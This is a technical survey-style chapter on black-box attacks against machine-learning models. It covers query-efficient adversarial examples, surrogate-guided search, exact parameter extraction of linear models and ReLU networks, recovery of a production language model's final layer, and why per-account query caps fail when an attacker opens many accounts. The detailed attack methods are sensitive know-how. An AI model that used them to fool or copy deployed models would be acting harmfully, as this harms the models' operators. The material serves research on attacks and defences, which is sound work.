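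Estimating a normal is much harder for text than for images, because text can't be shifted a tiny distance in a random direction. The smallest probe replaces one word, and a 20-word message with 10,000 possible words in each position has about 200,000 such replacements. Neighbouring words also affect the decision in the same direction less reliably than neighbouring pixels do, so grouping them saves fewer queries. Changing only a few words can still change the meaning a lot, as when deleting "not" reverses a sentence.

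## Using scores or a surrogate to save queries

Away from the decision boundary, small probes all return the same label, so an attacker with label-only access learns nothing from them. With score access, the attacker can learn from a probe anywhere. Suppose the spam filter also reports the sum that it compares with 10. For the blocked message at (2, 3), it reports 18. The attacker raises *x*₁ by 0.01 and gets 18.03, then raises *x*₂ by 0.01 instead and gets 18.04. From these three queries, the attacker learns that the sum rises by 3 per unit of *x*₁ and by 4 per unit of *x*₂, so the boundary normal is (3, 4).

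### Estimating a gradient from scores

For an image, the attacker can measure the slope of a class probability *P* one pixel value at a time:

∂*P*/∂*xᵢ* ≈ [*P*(*x* + *h**eᵢ*) − *P*(*x* − *h**eᵢ*)] / (2*h*)

Here *eᵢ* changes only the *i*th value and *h* is small. Estimating one gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost to 50 queries per estimate with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker probes in random directions *uᵢ*, drawn from a bell curve, and adds the directions up, each weighted by its measured slope:

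*ĝ* = (1/(2*n*σ)) · Σ [*P*(*x* + σ*uᵢ*) − *P*(*x* − σ*uᵢ*)] *uᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of probe pairs and σ is the size of each probe. The attacker then moves every pixel by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of *ĝ* at that pixel, and moves any pixel that has passed the permitted limit back to it.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier give randomly chosen wrong classes, with no pixel changing by more than 0.05.

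| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

The last figure is now mainly of historical interest. Their label-only attack estimated a substitute score by adding noise to the image 50 times and checking how often the target label survived, which wastes many queries. Better label-only attacks still do much worse than attacks that see scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and reported that the best label-only attack had a 20% success rate with 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw every score succeeded almost every time.

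Little of this gap comes from better estimates of the gradient's direction. By the same reasoning as for labels, *B* probes with scores in *d* dimensions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + *d*/*B*), compared with 1/√(1 + π*d*/(2*B*)) for labels at the boundary. With 1,000 probes and 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is 0.08 for scores and 0.06 for labels. One score therefore improves the estimate as much as about 1.6 labels, and NES loses even this advantage because it uses two queries for each direction.

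The larger benefit of scores is that the attacker can start at the original image, stay within the permitted distance, and see whether each step helped. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out that successive gradients in a score-based attack resemble each other because the steps are short, so the attacker can reuse earlier estimates. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump starts far from the original image and makes large jumps. On 50 ImageNet images, they found that HopSkipJump's successive gradients had little in common for about the first 50 steps.

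Many services return only the top few scores. This hardly matters to an attacker who will accept any wrong class, because the correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. An attacker who wants a particular class may not see it in the list. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from an image of the wanted class and gradually blended in the original, keeping the wanted class in the list throughout. In 2018 they used this method to make Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%, after changing pixels by at most 0.1.

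### Random search with the Square Attack

An attacker who can see the scores can also search without estimating a gradient. The Square Attack, published by Andriushchenko and colleagues in 2020, starts by adding random stripes to the image. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts the pixels in it by the full permitted amount, and keeps the change if the scores move toward a misclassification. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

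Suya and colleagues counted random searches of this kind among the best score-based attacks for a fixed limit on the change to the image. In one of their comparisons on ImageNet, the Square Attack fooled the target on every image with an average of 2,317 queries. In an untargeted test, noise alone fooled the target on about 35% of images with the first query, before the attack had received any feedback.

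### A surrogate's gradient as a guide

An attacker with a surrogate can use its gradient as a *prior*, an initial guess about which directions are worth probing. The Biased Boundary Attack (BBA) biases the steps of the Boundary Attack's random walk towards the surrogate's gradient. SQBA combines the surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's gradient estimate.

Using a prior in ray search is harder because the attacker finds the distance to the boundary by binary search and can't differentiate it. Xu and colleagues describe a solution from an attack called Prior-OPT. The attacker follows the ray on the surrogate until its class changes, which takes no queries to the target. There, the attacker computes the gradient of the difference between the surrogate's scores for the original class and the highest-scoring other class. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the distance to the surrogate's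 boundary along the ray.

The attacker then queries the target to measure how much its own distance, *f*, changes in the surrogate's direction, *p*, and in a direction *v* found with random probes perpendicular to *p*. Both have length 1, and the combined estimate is

*ĝ* = (∇*f* · *p*)*p* + (∇*f* · *v*)*v*

If the surrogate's direction is useless, its measured slope is close to zero, so the direction adds almost nothing to the sum. The attack still uses queries to measure the slope.

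This also explains how a surrogate can help when its gradient is almost orthogonal to the target's. The cosines between the gradients of the ImageNet networks discussed earlier were only 0.01 to 0.04. But in 150,528 dimensions, a label-only attacker would need about 24 random probes to reach a cosine of 0.01 and about 380 to reach 0.04, and the surrogate provides the same alignment in every round without those probes.

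Xu and colleagues tested these attacks on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, using surrogates also trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average l2 size of the change to the image at several query budgets. Their own attack, PARS-OPT, adds momentum to Prior-OPT. QEBA and ARS-OPT-S use no surrogate but search in fewer dimensions.

| Attack | Surrogates | Any error, 2,000 queries | Any error, 10,000 | Chosen class, 2,000 | Chosen class, 20,000 |
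|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| BBA | 1 | 28.44 | 14.19 | 56.28 | 22.63 |
| SQBA | 1 | 19.03 | 7.42 | – | – |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 18.13 | 4.03 | 49.84 | 19.80 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 13.67 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| QEBA | 0 | 16.54 | 3.66 | 58.31 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 0 | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |

A surrogate helps most when the query budget is small. With 2,000 queries, every attack that used a surrogate beat Sign-OPT. Given enough queries, though, Sign-OPT overtook BBA in both tests and Prior-OPT in the targeted test. One possible reason is that the surrogate leads the search to a part of the boundary that is close on the surrogate but not the closest on the target. Searching in fewer dimensions without a surrogate saved about as many queries, and it gave the best result in the table for targeted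 attacks with 20,000 queries.

### When the surrogate is a poor guide

A surrogate helps less when its design is very different from the target's. When Xu and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with a convolutional surrogate, Prior-OPT's average change after 2,000 queries was 39.45, compared with 53.40 for Sign-OPT. By 10,000 queries the two were almost equal, at 9.62 and 9.90. Adding a transformer as a second surrogate reduced Prior-OPT's average change to 17.98 after 2,000 queries and 4.90 after 10,000.

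In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) found the surrogates' gradients nearly orthogonal to the target's, so they used the surrogates to choose a starting point instead of trying to combine the gradients. The attacker makes an adversarial example on a group of surrogates and tries it on the target. If it transfers, the attack takes one query. Otherwise, the attacker starts a score-based search from the failed example, still measuring the permitted change from the original image.

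The table shows their results with NES as the search method. The average query count is the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of adversarial examples found. Attacks on the ordinary models had to produce a chosen class, while for attacks on the adversarially trained model any error counted as success.

| Target | Examples that transfer | NES alone: success, cost | Hybrid: success, cost |
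|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 62.8% | 77.5%, 3,284 | 89.2%, 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 98.8%, 1,091 | 99.8%, 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 100%, 18,797 | 100%, 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | 38.1%, 7,371 | 38.0%, 7,317 |

On ImageNet, the hybrid attack used 23% fewer queries although hardly any examples transferred, so most of the saving came from better starting points. On the adversarially trained model, it saved less than 1% of queries when the surrogates were ordinary networks. With adversarially trained surrogates, 40.7% of examples transferred and the saving rose to 32%. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, however, switching to these robust surrogates reduced the share of examples that transferred from 63.6% to 18.4%.

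Mixing ordinary and robust surrogates didn't solve the problem. Only 9.5% of the examples made using all five surrogates transferred to the robust model, perhaps because the attack concentrated on the ordinary surrogates, which are easier to fool. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained would have to try each kind on a few inputs and see which works.

Retraining the surrogates on the target's answers to the search queries does not always help. On digits, the share of examples that transferred rose from 60.6% to 76.9%. But on CIFAR-10 the share fell from 65.6% to 40.7%, and each adversarial example took more queries to find. The researchers suspect that the queries were too similar to one another to train a surrogate well, since each search stays close to a single image.

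### What each route costs

An attacker can reuse a surrogate, so whether training one saves queries depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to alter. Suppose training takes 6,400 queries, as in the attack on MetaMind's digit classifier, and probing takes 2,000 queries per input. Probing three inputs would take 6,000 queries, so the surrogate uses fewer queries only if the attacker wants to alter four or more.

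Success rates change this. If a share *t* of the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer and probing succeeds on a share *p* of inputs, then *n* inputs give *tn* successes for 6,400 queries or *pn* successes for 2,000*n*. Ignoring the single query that it takes to test each transferred example, the cost per success is equal when

*n* = 3.2 · *p*/*t*

| Examples that transfer (*t*) | Probing succeeds (*p*) | Inputs at break-even |
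|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 100% | 4 |
| 80% | 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 100% | 16 |
| 4% | 100% | 80 |

A transfer rate of 80% is realistic for digits with large changes, but the highest rate a single surrogate achieved for a chosen class on ImageNet was 4%. An attacker who must succeed on every input in a fixed set can try the surrogate first and probe only the inputs where transfer fails. If probing always works, the break-even point is still 3.2/*t*.

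The number of queries needed to build the surrogate varies just as much. At 45,000 queries, the most used in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, the break-even point would be 22.5 inputs, assuming perfect success rates. If a suitable public model already exists, the surrogate needs no queries, and it makes sense to try a transfer on every input before probing.

The number of queries needed also varies widely between inputs. After removing the images on which a transfer worked, Suya and colleagues found that the tenth of their ImageNet images needing the fewest queries took an average of 1,522 each, compared with 14,828 for all 100 images. An attacker who can choose among inputs will look for those that need few queries. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the researchers ranked images by how close the target's scores already were to an error. Finding ten more adversarial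 examples then took 1,248 queries, compared with 26,336 in random order. An operator who sets a query limit using the average could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker can do within that limit.

### Misleading comparisons between attacks

Papers often compare attacks that have different resources. For example, ODS-RGF, which used surrogates, beat the Square Attack, which had none. Suya, Suri and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates by trying a transfer attack first and searching only when it failed.

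| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0 | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 4 | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a failed transfer | 4 | 100% | 117 |

The original comparison showed that surrogates are useful, but not that ODS-RGF was a good way to use them. Similarly, PARS-OPT's lead over Sign-OPT in Xu and colleagues' table combines the effects of a surrogate and a better search, so it can't be credited to the surrogate alone.

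It is also unfair to rank a score-based attack above a label-only one because it needs fewer queries. A result is more informative when the score-based attack does worse. When Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a target that returned only the top score, it mostly did worse than SignFlip, which ignores scores. More information can't make the problem harder, so top-score attacks must still be far from the best possible. The survey found only one earlier attack designed for this setting, even though commercial services commonly return a short list of scores.

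Query averages that count only successful attacks make methods that abandon difficult inputs look more efficient. In the 2019 experiments, NES found adversarial examples for 4.7% of images against an adversarially trained digit classifier, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. It used 83,881 queries per success when failed attempts were included, but an average over successes alone could not have exceeded 4,000.

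Easy tests also hide differences between attacks. If noise fools the target model on a third of the images, any attack will do well on those images. Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, in which attacks must produce a chosen class, make smaller changes to the images, or fool robust models. Against one adversarially trained model, the success rates of the transfer attacks they tested differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

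Researchers usually fix the number of optimisation steps for attacks that run on a surrogate, but an attacker has no reason to do so. The survey's tests instead gave each attack the same running time. One attack's success rate at making the target predict a chosen class rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% with more steps, in less time than a slower attack needed for 40. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards, so an attacker who stopped once the surrogates were fooled would have lost most of the benefit.

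Running time can matter more than the number of queries if the target runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, hardware that hides the model's parameters, because the attacker can then query it almost without limit. A label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, succeeded more often than RayS, another label-only attack, when both were limited to few queries. But RayS did much better when both had the same running time.

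Most comparisons also assume that the attacker has an unusually good surrogate. In the survey's tests and those of Xu and colleagues, the surrogates were trained on the same public images as the target. The survey found no adversarial attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, which is probably the most common situation in practice.

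## Recovering a model's parameters exactly

A surrogate trained on the target's answers only approximates the target. For some kinds of model, an attacker can instead calculate the parameters from the answers and build a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the target on every input. This takes a few dozen queries for the simplest models and millions for a small neural network.

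### Solving equations

A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the sum *s* into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w* · *x* + β

An attacker who sees *p* can compute *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

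Suppose the spam filter from earlier returns the probability that a message is spam, with *s* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10. The attacker makes three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.5000 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0.9526 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 0.9820 | 4 |

Raising *x*₁ by 1 raises the sum by 3, and raising *x*₂ by 1 raises it by 4, so the weights are 3 and 4. The sum is 0 at (2, 1), so the bias is −(3 × 2 + 4 × 1) = −10. The attacker can now calculate the shortest path to the decision boundary as easily as someone with the weight file.

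Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on four public data sets and two they generated. It took 41 queries on average and 113 for the largest model, and the copies' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than a billionth. At Google's price in 2016, each attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, and the attacker can send them all in one batch because no query depends on an earlier answer.

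Extracting a model takes more queries when its inputs are processed before they reach it. By default, Amazon's service sorted the values of each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. The attacker first had to find the edges of the bins by searching for values at which the answer changed, so extracting a model with only two features took 278 queries.

With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, because each class's probability depends on the sums for all the classes, so the attacker solves them by numerical optimisation. For logistic regressions this still worked perfectly with one query per parameter, or 650 queries for a classifier of ten digits. For a network with a hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 parameters, the copy agreed with the target on 97.23% of random inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.99% after 11,125. The optimisation can find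 parameters that fit the answers but differ from the target's, so for networks this approach is closer to training a good surrogate than to solving for the weights.

A decision tree has no such equations. It sends each input down a series of branches to a leaf, which holds a class and a confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues used the class and score together to identify the leaf. Suppose an input with a size of 50 reaches a leaf. The attacker varies only the size, finds that the answer changes at 40 and at 60, and so learns that the leaf covers sizes between 40 and 60. Repeating this for every feature gives all the conditions for that leaf, and each change in the answer leads to another leaf to explore.

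This fails when different leaves return the same answer. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and the copy agreed with it on 86.40% of random inputs. But BigML, which hosted the tree, also accepted inputs with missing features and answered from the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed. These queries let the attacker work down from the root, and the resulting copy matched the original on every input tested.

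Recovering parameters can also expose training data, because some models store training examples among their parameters. Tramèr and colleagues built a digit classifier, a kernel logistic regression model, that stored 20 training images. They made 5,000 queries, each of which gave ten equations, and solved the resulting 50,000 equations to recover recognisable versions of the images.

### Linear models with labels alone

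With label-only access, the attacker can locate only the points where the sum is zero, which lie on the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek's attack finds enough of these points to work out the boundary of any linear classifier with two classes. In the filter example, the attacker fixes *x*₂ at 1 and finds by binary search that the label changes at *x*₁ = 2. With *x*₂ fixed at 2, it changes at *x*₁ = 2/3. The only straight line through both points is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ = 10.

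The same line can also be written as 6*x*₁ + 8*x*₂ = 20, and an attacker can't tell from labels which version the filter uses. The two versions give different probabilities but always the same class, so an attacker who wants to get a message past the filter doesn't need to know which one it uses.

In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, the Lowd-Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and at most 5,650, which is 50 per parameter instead of one. This is roughly the expected difference, since a binary label carries at most one bit of information and a high-precision score can carry dozens.

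They also tried *adaptive retraining*, a form of active learning that queries the target near the surrogate's own decision boundary. It took 827 queries on average to produce a surrogate that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs. Adaptive retraining did better than the Lowd-Meek attack with few queries, but worse once the attacker could make enough queries to search along every feature. Retraining also worked when the service itself converted categories such as "married" or "single" into numbers. The Lowd-Meek attack doesn't work there because the attacker can't vary those numbers smoothly.

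### How a ReLU neuron reveals its weights

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. If this sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and passes the sum to the next layer. Otherwise it is "off" and passes on zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function of its input. The slope of the output changes only at *critical points*, where some neuron's sum is zero.

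Take a small network with two neurons:

*f*(*x*) = 2 · ReLU(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10) + ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 4)

The attacker knows the model's design but none of its parameters. They hold *x*₂ at 1 and vary *x*₁. At *x*₁ = 0 the output is 2 and rises by 1 per unit, and at *x*₁ = 4 it is 18 and rises by 7 per unit. The lines through these two points with those slopes meet at *x*₁ = 2, at a height of 4. The attacker queries (2, 1) and gets 4, which confirms that it is a critical point. If other neurons had switched in between, the output would almost certainly have been different, and the attacker would have searched a shorter interval.

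The attacker then measures the slopes just to either side of the critical point.

| | Slope along *x*₁ | Slope along *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ = 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Below the line | 1 | −2 |
| Difference | 6 | 8 |

The second neuron is on throughout, so its contribution cancels and the difference comes only from the first. The values 6 and 8 are the first neuron's weights, 3 and 4, multiplied by the 2 in front of it. Its sum must be zero at (2, 1), so the bias for these scaled weights is −20. The result, ReLU(6*x*₁ + 8*x*₂ − 20), equals 2 · ReLU(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10) for every input, so the unknown scale does not affect the output.

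The unknown sign matters because a wrong choice gives a different network. For any number *t*, ReLU(*t*) = *t* + ReLU(−*t*), so a neuron that is active above the line produces the same change of slope as one that is active below it. The attacker therefore knows where the neuron switches but not on which side it is active.

### Working through the layers

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended this idea to networks with several hidden layers. They compare the problem to breaking a cipher, because both ciphers and neural networks alternate linear steps containing secret numbers with fixed nonlinear steps. The attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to compute the second layer's input for any query, and then treats the rest as a network with one layer fewer. This procedure has four complications.

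A critical point can come from a neuron in any layer. For a first-layer neuron, the critical points form a flat surface, so measurements at two of them give the same weights. The critical points of a deeper neuron form a surface that bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, and measurements at different places usually disagree, so the attacker keeps only the results that recur.

Beyond the first layer, the attacker can't choose a neuron's inputs freely. On average, half of the neurons in the previous layer output zero for any given input, and the weights applied to those zeros have no effect. Each critical point therefore reveals only some of a neuron's weights, so the attacker combines overlapping partial results from different points.

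Finding the signs is straightforward if every layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before. The attacker can then find one input that raises only the target neuron and another that lowers only that neuron, and the output stays the same on the "off" side. Most networks of practical interest widen somewhere, and for these the attack tries every combination of signs in a layer. Testing each combination takes no extra queries, but a layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

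Finally, small errors grow from one layer to the next. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable, so the attacker has to refine each layer with further queries before starting on the next.

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2020 had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and 100,480 parameters. Recovering it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the target's by more than about 0.00000004. A network with 4,020 parameters and two hidden layers, of 40 and 20 neurons, took about 370,000 queries to recover.

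### Finding the signs faster

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the search through sign combinations. Trying every combination doubles the work with each extra neuron, whereas the running time of a *polynomial-time* attack grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of neurons.

In the main technique, the attacker starts at a neuron's critical point and nudges the input in the direction that changes that neuron's sum the most. This change reaches later layers only if the nudge turns the neuron on. In a layer of *d* neurons, a nudge that changes the chosen neuron by ε changes each of the others by about ε/√*d*, so the others together contribute a change of length about ε. The layer's output therefore changes by about √2 · ε if the neuron turns on and ε if it turns off. Later layers blur this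 difference, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points. About 200 were enough for each neuron, except in the last hidden layer, which needed a separate method.

They tested this on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and about 1.2 million parameters. The method found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. That time covers only the signs, though it is sometimes reported as the time needed to extract the whole network. A later attack that combined both stages spent most of its time finding the weights up to sign, and its targets had no more than 100 hidden neurons.

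### Recovering a network from labels alone

All these attacks on networks need precise scores because they measure slopes. An attacker with label-only access can cross a critical point without seeing the label change. Chen and colleagues (not the team behind HopSkipJump) presented the first label-only version in 2024, but it took exponential time and they tested it only on networks with at most four neurons.

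*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) uses the shape of the decision boundary instead. The boundary is flat within a region where no neuron switches, and it bends where it meets a neuron's critical surface. An attacker can therefore detect the switch by following the boundary until it bends.

With three inputs, the boundary on either side of a bend is a flat sheet, and the two sheets meet along a straight line. Every point on that line is a critical point of the neuron that switched, so the line lies in the neuron's critical plane. Many planes contain the same line, so the attacker needs a second bend caused by the same neuron. The two lines together fix the plane, and hence the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. To tell whether two bends come from the same neuron, the attacker checks whether a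 single plane can contain both lines, which is very unlikely if the bends come from different neurons. With more inputs, the same geometry applies in higher dimensions.

To find the sign, the attacker moves along the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance is usually shorter on the side where the neuron is on, because its changes then reach the later layers and tend to make their neurons switch sooner. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 comparisons give 99% confidence in the sign.

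The target was another CIFAR-10 classifier, with 935,370 parameters and hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons. The table compares it with the earlier targets.

| Attack | Target returns | Hidden neurons | Parameters | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Exact score | 128 | 100,480 | Nothing |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Exact scores | 2,048 | 1.2 million | Finding weights up to sign |
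| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 832 | 935,370 | Errors from earlier layers, sorting of bends, queries for slopes |

The omissions in the last row are substantial. The researchers attacked each layer as if they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they say would take weeks without optimisation. They also calculated the direction of the boundary from the target's weights, whereas a real attacker would have to measure it with queries.

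By a rough estimate, the attack would take about 250 billion queries without that last shortcut, which would cost more than $120 million at Google's 2016 price. HopSkipJump can work with a crude estimate of the boundary normal from a hundred probes, but this attack needs a highly precise normal, which takes a separate binary search for nearly every one of the 3,072 inputs. At 40 queries per search, one normal takes about 123,000 queries. Each bend needs two normals, and the researchers assume about a million bends in their discussion of sorting. Better methods could greatly reduce the total, but the experiment is much stronger evidence for the theory than for a practical threat.

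### Does the label-only attack really run in polynomial time?

The claim depends on the attacker finding bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that some neurons hardly ever switch. Missing a *dead* neuron, which is almost always off, does little harm because it rarely contributes to the output. A *persistent* neuron, which is almost always on, affects nearly every output, yet the attacker almost never sees the bend needed to recover it.

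To measure how common this is, they trained networks with 20 layers, most of them 256 neurons wide, on images of digits and clothing. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was on. The probability of switching for the neuron that switched least in each layer fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the neuron is on. This product is the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states. It is 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time and 0.000002 for one that is off once in a million inputs, so the attacker would need about 250,000 times as many bends to find one for the second neuron.

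Earlier researchers knew about such neurons but thought them harmless. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argued that the next layer's linear step would absorb a neuron that is always on, and they found none in their trained network. Carlini and colleagues considered them rare in 2024. Those networks had eight and four hidden layers, so the findings don't contradict what Ito and colleagues saw at 20 layers.

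The absorption argument is weaker in an attack that works layer by layer. An always-on neuron outputs a linear function of its inputs. The other neurons in its layer output only the positive parts of their own sums, and in general no combination of those outputs can reproduce that linear function. If the attacker leaves the neuron out, the equations for the next layer lack a term, and Ito and colleagues show that this causes an error that remains even with perfect arithmetic. The error carries over into later layers.

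Their own solution, *cross-layer extraction*, recovers the missing neuron from its effect on bends in the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy then matches the target as long as the persistent and dead neurons stay in their usual states. It may not be strictly functionally equivalent, but an attacker would almost never come across an input on which the two models differ.

The objection is right about the published attack, which searches for bends from random inputs. It doesn't prove that every attack must take exponential time on these networks, since a better search might move towards inputs that switch a neuron that rarely switches. Networks without residual connections, which let information skip layers, are also rarely 20 layers deep in practice.

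Some networks, though, cannot be extracted with few queries by any method. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks of width 3*k* take on the order of *p*^*k* queries to extract, even with full scores, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. Such a network can return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, and the attacker learns nothing about that region until a query happens to land in it. With 256 shades per pixel and *k* = 10, a network only 30 neurons wide would need about 10²⁴ queries. Any claim that extraction takes polynomial time must therefore exclude such networks, and the disagreement is about how closely deep trained networks resemble them.

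Jagielski and colleagues also show that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with the weights of both, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Researchers who own the target can often bound how much a copy's outputs differ from the target's by comparing weights, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2020, but an attacker can only compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

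### What an exact copy adds for an attacker

An adversarial example made on a functionally equivalent copy always works on the target. The copy also has the same gradients, so the attacker has everything that white-box access would give. The 2020 copy with 100,480 parameters was almost functionally equivalent. If the network were used to choose between two classes by whether its score was positive, the copy and target could disagree only on inputs with scores within 0.00000004 of zero. By contrast, copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained with the target's exact set-up agreed with it on only about two thirds of adversarial examples.

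Exact recovery is the best attack on a linear spam filter that returns probabilities, because a few dozen queries give the attacker a copy that works for every future message. For neural networks, it usually takes too many queries to be worthwhile. The 3 million queries for that small digit network are more than 450 times the 6,400 that Papernot and colleagues used for a surrogate of MetaMind's classifier. With 3 million queries, an attacker who spent 2,000 per image on direct probing could attack about 1,500 images. An exact copy makes more sense for someone who wants to study the model closely, for example to extract private training data.

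### Obstacles to recovering large models

The published attacks on deep networks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and faces a model that computes with high precision. An image service that accepts only files with 256 levels per pixel violates the second assumption, because the attacker can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure slopes. A company may also keep the architecture secret. Carlini and colleagues said in 2020 that their method would easily fail if the computation were noisy, the attack were detected, or the model returned only labels. The later label-only attack still needs consistent answers and precise inputs.

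The type of network matters even more, because the attacks need neurons that switch abruptly, as ReLU units do. Convolutional networks can qualify, since a convolution is a linear step with many shared weights. Many language models use smooth activation functions, and their attention layers multiply input-dependent quantities together. Such a network has no linear regions and no sharp critical points for the attacks to find.

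Model size would be an obstacle even if the method applied. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on its largest target. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would take 2.1 trillion queries, which would cost about $1 billion at $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

An attacker can still recover part of a large language model. Its last layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 50,000 entries, but the scores depend on only *h* numbers, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of at most *h* fixed lists. Suppose a toy model has a five-word vocabulary and *h* = 2, and two prompts give the scores (1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2). The scores for any other prompt must be a weighted sum of these, such as (2, 1, 5, 1, 8), which is twice the first plus the second.

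The attacker collects lists of scores until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists that aren't such sums is *h*, the model's internal width, and those lists also give the final matrix, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this approach on two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, finding widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and recovering the final matrices for less than $20. The earlier layers, which turn a prompt into those internal numbers, remained unknown, so the result doesn't give an attacker the gradients needed to craft an adversarial prompt.

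## Limiting how many queries a user can make

Operators often cap how many queries each user can make. The argument for using a cap as a defence is that attacks need many queries, so a strict enough cap stops them.

Only some attacks need many queries. Extracting a linear model from its scores took 41 queries on average, and an adversarial example made on a public model needs no queries until the attacker tries it on the target. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists query budgets for several surrogate-training attacks, ranging from under 10,000 for an attacker with data from the target's own task to 20 million for one with only generated images.

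A limit also applies to each account, and one person can open several. An attack that needs *Q* queries lasts *Q*/(*A* · *L*) days with *A* accounts and a limit of *L* queries per account per day. The table shows the number of days for a limit of 1,000, rounded up to whole days. In the last row, *Q* is the number of exchanges in the copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, discussed below.

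| Attack | Queries | 1 account | 100 accounts | 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a linear model | 41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probing for one image | 5,000 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate of a digit classifier | 6,400 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate of a photo classifier | 45,000 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact copy of a small neural network | 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1 |
| Copying language models | 16,000,000 | 16,000 | 160 | 4 |

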